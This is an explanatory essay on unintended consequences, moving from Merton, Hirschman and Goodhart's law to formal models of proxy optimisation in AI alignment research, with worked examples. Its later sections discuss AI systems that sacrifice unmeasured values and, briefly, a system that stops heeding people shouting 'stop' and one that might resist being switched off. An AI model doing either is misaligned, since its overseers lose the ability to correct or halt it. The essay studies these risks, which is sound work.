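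Merton paid particular attention to habits. An action becomes a habit because it has worked, and it usually continues to work. But repetition makes it automatic, so the person may not notice that circumstances have changed. A shopkeeper who has ordered twenty boxes of ice cream every June for years may do so again the year the school next door closes. The Bank of England's equations for the demand for money had a similar weakness, because they relied on data from years when the banks were running a cartel.

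Mistakes that come from following a routine are not always foolish, because nobody can reconsider every routine every day. Merton also described errors that are harder to excuse, from carelessness to an obsessive refusal to look at part of a problem. One of these is wishful thinking, in which someone who desperately wants a plan to succeed may act on conditions he has only imagined and then be surprised by the result.

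### Interests and values that exclude other considerations

Merton's third factor, "imperious immediacy of interest", applies when someone wants the immediate result of an action so much that he does not consider its other results. Merton's example is a couple who practise birth control to save money. They may think only about their budget, but their decision also affects whether their child grows up with brothers and sisters. If many couples do the same, their decisions affect the growth and age structure of the population.

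Merton thought that wanting something strongly often produces an emotional bias that prevents people from calculating the consequences of pursuing it, even though it also gives them a reason to calculate. An action may then be a rational way to achieve one goal and still damage other things the same person values. Merton wrote that the effects of an action "ramify into other spheres of value and interest" because nobody acts in isolation.

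This brings Merton close to explaining why unintended effects might be bad more often than good. But he also illustrates the factor with Adam Smith's merchant, who cares only about his own profit and benefits society without intending to, so neglecting a value need not harm it. Harm is more likely when the pursuit uses up something the neglected value depends on, as test practice at the school uses up the hours for music.

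The fourth factor is basic values, which lead people to ignore further consequences because they believe they have a duty to act. Merton took his main example from Weber's account of the Protestant ethic. Devout Protestants worked hard and spent little because they thought God required it. This made them rich, and their wealth weakened the austere religion that had produced it. Merton concluded that realising a set of values may lead people to abandon them, which is a case of changed ends, as that term was used for the school. He named Hegel and Wundt among those who had recognised the process.

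Merton called it "incontestable" that such changes occur. They may well occur, but Weber's account cannot show how often, and historians still argue about whether it is right even for the Protestants.

Interests and values exclude other considerations in different ways. A couple worried about money might change their plans if someone showed them what those plans would cost later. A person who believes that God forbids lying may hear about all the harm the truth will do and still refuse to lie. More information will not change what he does, but the harm will no longer surprise him.

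### Predictions that change what they predict

Merton's last factor, which is found only in human affairs, is that a public prediction may change what people do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated and that workers would become poorer. According to Merton, socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise and bargain collectively, which slowed or even prevented what Marx had predicted. Merton's own problem of attribution applies here, because British workers had formed trade unions before Marx published anything and might have gained better wages without him.

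*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the opposite case. In an invented example, a sound bank fails because a rumour that it is insolvent leads its customers to withdraw their money. The customers then think the rumour was true all along. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy" and referred readers to his earlier article for a general account.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a stricter definition. Someone must act on a belief and thereby make it true, and at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes the British custom of driving on the left, since drivers know they do it because everyone else does. To test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, Biggs asks whether a different belief would have led to a different result. If the bank had already been insolvent,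 it would have failed whatever its customers believed.

Biggs also uses Marxism as an example, but of a prediction that can fulfil itself. If enough people believe that capitalism is bound to end in revolution, they may start one. Expecting a revolution may lead a worker to buy a rifle or a factory owner to raise wages, so the same prediction can fulfil or defeat itself depending on who believes it and what they do about it.

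Merton wrote that forecasters assume other things will remain equal, and that a published forecast is itself a new "other thing". However, a forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose 6,000 drivers plan to use a motorway, and one of them stays at home for every two cars the radio forecasts. If the forecast is x, the number of cars that actually come is

6,000 − x/2

If the forecast is 6,000 cars, only 3,000 come, but if it is 4,000, then 2,000 drivers stay at home and 4,000 come, as forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast that remains correct after people react to it exists under fairly general conditions, provided that their response varies smoothly and within limits. The forecaster still has to know how people will respond, and somebody introducing a new policy usually does not know this.

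### Effects that people foresee and accept

Merton did not estimate how common each factor is, and his categories overlap. The shopkeeper's mistake, for example, could count as error or as ignorance. Later sociologists accepted, extended, altered or replaced his list, but Mica finds that they rarely took account of one another's changes. They also renamed the problem. Most people now speak of "unintended" rather than "unanticipated" consequences, and many treat the two words as synonyms.

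Frank de Zwart, a Dutch political scientist, criticised this habit in 2015. He found about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" on Google Scholar and only about 15,000 for "unanticipated consequences". He blames Merton himself for much of the confusion. Merton was careful in the 1936 article to write about what people fail to foresee, but he used the two words interchangeably in his later and much more famous book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*.

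Treating "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms makes it easy to overlook effects that people foresee and accept, such as the decline of the school's choir. The head teacher foresaw that decline, so we need to ask why she went ahead, and Merton's five factors were not meant to answer that question.

One of de Zwart's examples is China's one-child policy. Many couples wanted a son, and by 2010 the country had 118 male births for every 100 female births. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had expected a shortage of girls, although scholars often call it an unintended consequence, which suggests that the government was surprised. Party propagandists knew that some rural couples might abandon or kill their daughters, and the authorities prevented scholars from studying the subject.

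De Zwart also cites Daniel Ellsberg's research on the Vietnam War, which found that military and civilian advisers had repeatedly told presidents what was likely to happen. Many Americans nevertheless believed that the presidents had stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time. A leader who goes ahead after such warnings has a good reason to call the results "unintended", because he would rather people thought they were an accident. Merton's rider did the opposite when he fell from his horse and claimed he had dismounted.

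Critics of a policy may also foresee its effects. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* describes how the philosopher John Locke opposed a legal limit on interest rates that was supposed to help borrowers. Locke argued that lenders and borrowers would find ways around the limit and that the borrowers would bear the cost. If this had happened after Parliament passed the law, it would have been strange to call it unforeseeable, since Locke had predicted it.

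De Zwart's distinction is useful, but he treats foresight as something a person either has or lacks. His scheme omits results that someone intends but does not expect, such as scoring from the halfway line in football. Foresight also varies in strength. Knowing that some parents *might* kill their daughters is different from expecting a national shortage of girls. Anyone who accuses a government of having foreseen a disaster should say how likely the government thought it was.

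### Hirschman on the claim that reforms backfire

Talk of unforeseen consequences can also be a political weapon. Hirschman (1982) observed that the idea of unintended effects arose at about the same time as the belief that people could perfect society, and was "tailor-made" to neutralise it. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) examined one version of the argument, which he called the perversity thesis. It holds that a reform will worsen the very thing it is supposed to improve, which is a stronger claim than that the reform will be expensive or have unwelcome side effects.

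Hirschman found this argument in many debates. In 1790 Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy. In the 1890s Gustave Le Bon argued that laws meant to protect liberty and equality would increasingly turn democracy into rule by bureaucrats. English writers in the early nineteenth century held that aid to the poor created more poverty, and in 1984 Charles Murray argued the same about American welfare. The New York Review of Books gives a more recent example, the claim that gun control will increase violence.

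The repetition shows that the argument is popular, but it is not evidence that the argument is false. Burke was largely right about what happened next in France. Hirschman therefore gave separate reasons to think that perverse effects are less common than people claim. Some unintended effects are welcome, and some policies have hardly any unintended effects. For example, few people would blind themselves to get a disability pension. Sometimes an unwelcome effect reduces a policy's benefit without cancelling it.

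His example is the seat belt, which may make some drivers less careful. Some invented numbers show how large this effect would have to be. Suppose belts reduce the number of deaths per accident by 40 per cent, and careless driving increases the number of accidents by a fraction x. Total deaths are then

0.6 × (1 + x)

times what they were before. If x is 0.1, deaths fall by 34 per cent. They rise only if x is greater than two-thirds, so careless driving would have to increase accidents by more than 67 per cent. Hirschman thought it "quite unlikely" that total deaths would rise, but he presented no accident figures. Pedestrians could also be worse off even if total deaths fell, because they don't wear belts.

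Hirschman had studied a 1936 land reform law in Colombia that was meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts claimed that it had only led landowners to evict their tenants, but he concluded from the historical record that the law had done much of what it was meant to do. This is only one case, but it shows that a widely repeated story of failure can be wrong. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that the evidence sometimes supports such objections to reform, but that they are often speculation.

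Acting on the fear of a perverse effect can itself do harm. In 1834 England replaced its more generous poor relief with workhouses, which were made unpleasant so that nobody would become idle to get into them. The workhouses separated families and stigmatised the people who had to live in them. In Hirschman's view, the public outcry discredited the argument against poor relief for decades.

Most of this criticism does not apply to Merton. He said that unforeseen effects may be welcome, and he ended his article by rejecting any blanket statement about whether social planning can work. Hirschman even argues that the perversity thesis goes against the idea of unintended consequences, because that idea made society look uncertain, whereas people who always expect the opposite of what reformers want treat it as predictable.

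One passage in Merton is more open to Hirschman's objection. In Goethe's *Faust*, the devil describes himself as part of a force that always wills evil and always does good. Hirschman says that Burke in effect swapped good and evil in this line. Merton literally swapped them when he summed up how people's values can destroy themselves, so that the force always wills good and always does evil. As a general law, this would be just the sort of claim Hirschman objects to. But Merton claims only that realising values *may* lead people to renounce them, so the line from Goethe seems to be a flourish.

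Hirschman's most general argument is that governments repeat and adjust their policies, so they have a good chance of noticing when one is backfiring. This is plausible if the people in charge can see the harm. Merton's factors suggest that they may not see it when, for example, they act out of habit or care only about the immediate result. Hirschman's argument is also doubtful when officials judge a policy by a proxy. An education authority that judges its policy by test scores will learn from experience to ask for more test practice.

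## Models in which the neglected parts of a goal are sacrificed

An education authority that keeps asking for more test practice has to take the hours from something else. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described this problem in general terms. Suppose the state of the world depends on n variables, but a system's objective depends on only k of them. Russell wrote that the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

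Neglected variables often go to extremes, but not always. It happens when changing the variable helps to achieve the objective. For example, software might plan delivery rounds with the sole objective of finishing them as early as possible. This objective mentions neither the drivers' lunch break nor the colour of the vans. The software will cut the lunch break to nothing if it can, because every minute cut makes the rounds finish earlier, but it will leave the colour as it is, because repainting the vans saves no time.

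*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. A person gives a robot an incomplete goal, and the paper examines when the robot's work leaves that person worse off than before.

### The model

The state of the world is a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each number measures one feature that people care about, such as how well a town's children read or how much music they play. More of a feature is always better, other things being equal.

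True utility, u(s), measures how good a state s is overall. It depends on all n features and rises whenever one of them rises. In the school example, it stands for everything the town wants for its children. Nobody can write this function down, so the robot receives a proxy, û, which depends on only k of the features, where k is less than n. The proxy also rises with each feature it includes. The features it leaves out are called "unmentioned".

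Resources are limited, so not every state is possible. A cost function c(s) rises with every feature, and a state is affordable only if c(s) is zero or less. Each feature also has a lower bound bᵢ, since a school cannot teach fewer than zero hours of music. The possible states are therefore

S = {s : c(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i}

The robot starts at some state s₀ and moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can get. The model doesn't specify the route.

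Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that ranks videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

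Suppose, using invented figures, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so true utility is 16. As the service raises revenue and engagement together and the other two shrink, true utility climbs to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to about 14.1.

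### Why unmentioned features end at their lower bounds

The model's basic theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose the process has settled, but an unmentioned feature, say music, is still above its lower bound. Reducing music slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on music, but it would lower the cost, because cost rises with every feature. The lower cost leaves room for a small increase in a feature that the proxy does include, say reading scores. The resulting state is possible and has a higher proxy value. The earlier state therefore did not maximize the proxy, and the process would not have settled there.

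These models rely heavily on the assumption that cutting any feature frees resources for the others. Many neglected features do compete with the proxy for time, money or attention, but some help to raise it. Children who have not slept do badly in reading tests, so a head teacher who cares only about scores still has a reason to want them to sleep, but only as much as the scores require, which may be less than the children need.

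### An example with two features

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model using a simple case. There are two features, x for happiness and y for beauty, and true utility is x + y. Both have a lower bound of zero, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Because of the powers of two, each further unit of a feature requires twice the resources of the one before. The best possible state has equal amounts of both features, x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, which gives a true utility of about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

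The optimiser starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6 and 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 available units are in use. If it uses the four spare units first, it can raise x to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 without reducing beauty (y). After that, it can raise x only by reducing y.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
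| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Once the spare units are gone, a small gain in x reduces y by one and a half times as much. By x = 4, the loss is four times the gain, and true utility is back where it started. At the end, the loss is nineteen times the gain. The last quarter of a unit of happiness uses up two units of beauty. Everything beyond 3.58 is proxy failure, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls "overoptimisation".

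If the optimiser starts at (2, 2) instead, true utility begins at 4. There is more to spare, so x can rise to 4 while y stays at 2, and true utility reaches 6. The optimiser then follows the same path to the same corner, where true utility is 4.25. This loses most of the gain but is still slightly better than the start. The reading scores in the school example showed the same two outcomes, at eight and at six hours of practice.

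### The condition called compactness

Neither one worked example nor the theorem about lower bounds can show how general this pattern is. An unmentioned feature might be worth less than the resources it uses, in which case people are better off without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which people are certain to end up worse off.

Neth's Compactness condition requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of all states that reach that level and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. A set is compact if it includes its own edge and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is bad.

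If Compactness holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned feature has a low enough lower bound. The example of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the optimiser would push it there, x would reach about 4.32 and true utility would be about −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, true utility would be about −95.7, and x would be less than a ten-thousandth of a unit higher than at −10.

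In another of Neth's examples, Compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y takes up as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so replacing x with y always raises true utility, however far x falls. If the designer had chosen x as the proxy, replacing y with x would always have lowered true utility. The guarantee therefore fails if even one possible proxy is harmless, even though others do harm.

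Neth thinks Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold when optimisation does no harm. For example, the run from (2, 2) ended higher than it began because beauty could not fall below zero. In another case he describes, Compactness holds and the optimiser reaches the best possible state, because the unmentioned feature requires so many resources that the best state contains none of it.

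Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the proviso about low lower bounds, but it is easy to miss in their summary that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person "arbitrarily worse off". That claim is false for their own ranking example, however low the bounds are. Negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would free no attention. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, true utility stops falling at 14.1.

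Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Suppose nothing can be worse than zero. Then every affordable state reaches the level of zero, and the affordable states stretch away without end towards less and less of everything, so they do not form a compact set. Yet proxies can obviously fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, Neth rescales true utility in his example to

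1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks all the states exactly as before, and the optimiser still ends in the corner.

He is right that a condition for proxy failure should not depend on such a rescaling, but the size of the loss does depend on it. On the new scale, the run from (3, 3) falls from about 0.998 to 0.986. So someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get may agree that optimisation makes things worse but deny that it is a catastrophe.

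### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two conditions of his own. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. It holds in his example, where the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. An optimiser of the proxy ends with no beauty, so it cannot end in the best state. This result is modest, because the run from (2, 2) also missed the best state and still did a little good.

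Actual Balance instead holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its lower bound, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present. The best state without beauty has a true utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Wherever it holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

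These conditions assume less about true utility than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. They can therefore appeal to people who doubt that anyone can put numbers on how good the world is.

Neth argues that Minimal Balance holds in the world by imagining the features as people who bargain over a fixed budget. A fair settlement would give something to at least one person who is absent from the negotiations. This is suggestive, but people deserve a share in a way that features do not, and some features may not be worth any of the budget. For Actual Balance, he appeals to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it up. The present arrangement may be far from ideal, but there is probably some reason why it contains what it does.

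Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain. Anyone who grants that nothing could make up for the complete loss of beauty has already granted that a process which removes all beauty does harm. The theorem then shows that optimising the proxy is such a process. The condition is still useful, because people can ask whether it holds in a particular case. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. Most academics would say that no number of papers could make up for their having no significance.

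The school is a harder case because some parents might accept the end of music lessons if their children read much better. Actual Balance would then fail for music, but a weaker assumption is enough for the argument. The optimiser cuts *every* unmentioned feature, so the result is bad if losing all of them together is worse than the present. Parents who would give up music may not be willing to give up sport, art and playtime as well.

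The two starting points also suggest that a crude target does less harm where things are already bad. Even an obsession with test practice might be an improvement in a town where hardly any child can read, but a good school has more to lose from it.

### How much a proxy costs

Neth defines two measures of the damage. Let s* be the state in which the optimiser ends. The ideal proxy loss compares it with the best possible state, and the actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point:

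ideal loss = max u(s) − u(s*)

actual loss = u(s₀) − u(s*)

In the example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, wherever the optimiser starts. The actual loss is 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 if it starts at (3, 3). If it starts at (2, 2), the loss is 4 − 4.25 = −0.25, which is a gain.

The ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up to find out what one really wants and pursue that instead. The person should measure beauty if doing so would lower her utility by 2 units, but put up with the proxy if it would lower it by 3. This assumes that she would otherwise pursue the proxy as far as she can. If she starts at (3, 3) and knows to stop when x reaches 3.58, she ends up only about 0.06 units short of the best possible state, so she should give up almost nothing to measure beauty.

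Neth thinks this creates a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function that captures everything they care about is too complicated to write down, but maximising a simpler one, such as income, eventually has bad results because it leaves things out. He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some quantity are often self-defeating in the long run. His examples include cost-benefit analysis and the metrics used in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

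The conclusion applies less to people who use such metrics sparingly. An official who compares the costs and benefits of two bridges is not searching all possible states, and neither bridge is likely to eliminate something the metric omits, such as beauty. The argument applies better to an institution that pursues the same metric year after year and finds increasingly ingenious ways to improve it.

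### Remedies

Some decision theorists might reply that people don't need to write down a utility function, only to have consistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few such axioms acts as if she were maximising some utility function.

Neth answers that consistency is far too weak a requirement. An agent that always prefers more x, no matter what happens to y, is consistent and will still choose the corner solution, sacrificing y for x. Requiring an AI system to learn human preferences brings back the original difficulty, because the same theorems imply that learning someone's preferences is equivalent, under suitable assumptions, to learning her utility function.

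A more promising idea is to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true utility that a small increase in it brings, divided by what the increase costs:

(∂u/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ)

In the ranking example, a feature's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the starting figures, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being. It therefore makes sense for the person to let the service pursue revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal, and then stop it.

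Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in general. If the person keeps updating the proxy to include the most sensitive features, she can be sure of improvement until features inside and outside the proxy tie in sensitivity. The system must not change the world too fast for her to react, which Wiener also worried about, and it must not waste resources. A wasteful system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately.

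They also consider a system that leaves all unmentioned features unchanged. In Neth's example, such a system would hold beauty at 3 and stop at a true utility of 6.58. If the person combines this restriction with a changing proxy made up of the most and least sensitive features, the process reaches the best possible state. But the system would have to protect many features that nobody has listed.

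Neth objects that the person would have to measure every feature and true utility to know which features are most sensitive, and if she could do that, she would not need a proxy. This is a strong objection to the procedure in the proof, but a weaker one to the general idea of revising proxies, which he accepts. For example, parents can notice that music has become scarce without calculating a derivative. Using several proxies at once also helps, but only with features that somebody can measure.

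His last suggestion is to "chill", which means pursuing the best proxy we have, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge, because we only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. It might not find the best state, but it would do well in the example, where the run from (3, 3) would end at about 6.58 and the run from (2, 2) at 6. Researchers have proposed a similar rule for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards.

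It is difficult to notice the decline in time. True utility in the example falls slowly at first and then very steeply, so an observer who reacts only when x reaches 4.2 has already lost more than the process gained. Real effects may also appear late. The education authority wants its pupils to be readers at thirty, and by the time it could find out whether they are, it would have drilled two decades of children for the tests. If reading did decline, the authority would still need to know whether the tests or something else, such as mobile phones, caused the decline. Neth adds that institutions may have reasons to continue with a failing proxy, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

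### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. An optimiser might reach the corner in a week or in a thousand years, and Neth notes that we can't be more definite without further assumptions about its route. In practice, many things can interrupt it. For example, a law may require two hours of music a week, a new head teacher may arrive, or the school may not know how to raise its scores further.

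The model also leaves out how other people react. Teachers do not learn to drill the test, and companies do not borrow money in order to deposit it, as they did in Britain in the 1970s. The only actor is the optimiser, and it knows exactly how to achieve its goal. Strategic behaviour could make outcomes worse than the model predicts, or better if people defend the neglected features, as musicians' parents tend to do by writing letters.

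The model has no uncertainty, although Neth sketches a way to add some by replacing each feature with its expected value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat uncertainty more fully in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model both the environment and the designer's wishes as random, and give the agent a proxy with limited information about those wishes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind produces catastrophic outcomes. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information.

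An incompetent agent, in contrast, is harmless. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller will fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal might rearrange the world. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and can even produce valuable outcomes, so an intermediate level is best here too, as it was at x = 3.58. Their result applies when the current world has considerable value and pursuing an arbitrary goal would destroy nearly all of that value. This condition resembles Actual Balance, so someone who rejects Actual Balance has reason to question this condition too.

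A proxy can also fail by including every feature but giving some of them the wrong weight. If the optimiser in Neth's example maximises 2x + y instead of x + y, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74), with a true utility of 6.47. This is better than either starting point and only 0.17 below the maximum. The run from (3, 3) would end below its starting utility of 6 only if the proxy weighted happiness more than four times as heavily as beauty. At least in this case, giving beauty too little weight is much better than leaving it out.

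Other errors do more harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. People value the four possible combinations of settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for a crash. The system has learned the first three values correctly but values the crash at 1, so if it optimises well enough, it will crash the trains.

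Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can lead to disaster. The more states there are, the lower the error rate that can be disastrous. But their theorem shows only that a disastrous proxy exists among those that pass a given test of accuracy. A real training process might rarely produce such a proxy, since the proxy's one mistake would have to be about a terrible state and rate that state above all others.

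## Models in which selection exploits errors in the measure

Proxies that rate a terrible state above all others may be rare, but someone who searches hard for high scores is likely to find whatever mistakes a proxy contains. Suppose an education authority tests 1,000 reading programmes and adopts the one with the best results. That programme is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky trial, because luck helps a programme reach the top. Even if the trials are accurate on average for every programme, the winner's result can be too high.

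### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure *regressional* when choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. The pupil with the top score on a reading test usually reads well, but she probably also made some lucky guesses and will do slightly worse next time. Nobody can avoid this entirely, because every measure contains some error.

In an *extremal* failure, the measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values than in the ordinary range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit. An insurer who estimates damage from the gauge's readings, based on data from ordinary storms, will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

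A failure is *causal* if the person using the measure breaks its link to the goal by acting on the measure. For example, a company may correctly measure the wind in a valley and then build so many windmills there that they slow it. *Adversarial* failures involve other people with their own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

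Regressional and extremal failures can happen when someone chooses among things that already exist, even if nobody responds to the measure. This makes them easier to study mathematically. Regressional failure can be harmless or serious, depending on what the errors in the measure are like.

### How much of a high score is luck

Let G be the goal, X the error and M the measure, so that

M = G + X

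Suppose that G and X are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a candidate scores m, how good is it really? G and X have the same distribution, so nothing in the score suggests that one contributed more than the other. On average, each contributed half:

E[G | M = m] = m/2

The standard deviation of M is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on M, but its value on the goal is only about 2.3. If the authority could observe the goal directly, it could choose a candidate with a value of 3.24.

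The top scorer among a million candidates has a score of about 6.9 but an actual performance of about 3.4. A wider search therefore increases the gap between score and performance, but it also finds better candidates. This differs from the proxy failure at the school, where more test practice eventually made the children's reading worse. The authority should still choose the candidate with the highest score, but it should expect performance to fall short of that score.

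James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this kind of disappointment the "optimizer's curse". Their paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

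The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. If one option is far better than the others, it will nearly always have the highest estimate, so luck has little to do with its selection. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

Their remedy is to adjust each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this means halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The adjustment matters more when some estimates are less reliable than others. The online encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's Curse*, on Arbital, describes five actions that are worth 10 each, with a standard deviation of 2 in the estimates, and five that are worth −20 each, with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who takes the highest estimate will choose a bad action about nine times in ten, compared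 with five times in ten for someone who chooses at random.

In this case, selection does real harm even though the errors are normally distributed, because the worst actions have the largest errors. The remedy works well if the person knows how reliable each estimate is. The ten actions have an average value of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. Starting from those figures, she would reduce an estimate of 96 for an uncertain action to about −3 but leave an estimate of 12 for one of the others almost unchanged, so she would choose a good action.

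### Goodhart's curse

Arbital objects that people can also be wrong about how reliable their estimates are, so a wide enough search will find the options about which they are most overconfident. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this problem with Goodhart's law. If people give a powerful AI system a utility function U that is meant to match their values V, the system will tend to find outcomes where U is higher than V. This happens even if the system isn't hostile, because very high values of U are most likely to occur where U exceeds V.

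The system could be made to treat U as an uncertain estimate of what people want, so that it is cautious and listens to their objections, but Arbital argues that someone must still define what it is estimating. Suppose the definition refers to human brains in a way that mistakenly implies that people most want heroin. An early system doesn't know enough about brains to discover this, so it treats people shouting "stop" as evidence about what they want. A later system that has scanned a brain is certain about its target, so it has nothing more to learn from the shouting.

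The example shows that uncertainty protects people only while it lasts, and only if it covers the mistakes they actually made. It doesn't show that every small error in a definition leads to disaster. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and choosing the highest score normally works well. Much of the later mathematical work is an attempt to state those conditions.

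### What changes when errors can be enormous

A distribution is *light-tailed* if very large values become rare at least as fast as some decaying exponential function, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly than any such function. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. For example, adult height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. Nobody is ten times as tall as average, but many people are a thousand times as rich.

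Suppose G is still standard normal, but X now follows the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expected goal at each score is then quite different.

| Score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the expected goal rises until the score reaches about 3, then falls back toward zero, the average for a candidate chosen at random. At high scores it is roughly 4 divided by the score. The heavy-tailed error has three times the variance of the normal one, but the larger variance doesn't cause the decline. With a normal error of the same variance, the expected goal would be a quarter of the score, so it would keep rising as the score rose.

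Two candidates that both score 10, one with a goal value of 0 and the other with a goal value of 1, show why the tail matters. The first needs an error of 10 and the second an error of 9. A normal error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, so a candidate that scores 10 very probably has a high goal value. With the heavy-tailed error, 9 is only about one and a half times as likely as 10. A good candidate is therefore hardly more likely to score 10 than a mediocre one, and there are many more mediocre candidates.

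### Weak and strong versions of the law

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same equation to study the correlation between the measure and the goal when someone keeps only the options with the highest scores, such as the top 1 per cent. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation within that group is close to zero, so that selecting more strictly is useless, and a strong one if it is negative, so that selecting more strictly does harm.

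Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, which is borderline light-tailed, the expected goal rises to a plateau and stays there. If the error follows a *power law*, so its probability density falls in proportion to x^(−β) for some number β, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average of one half.

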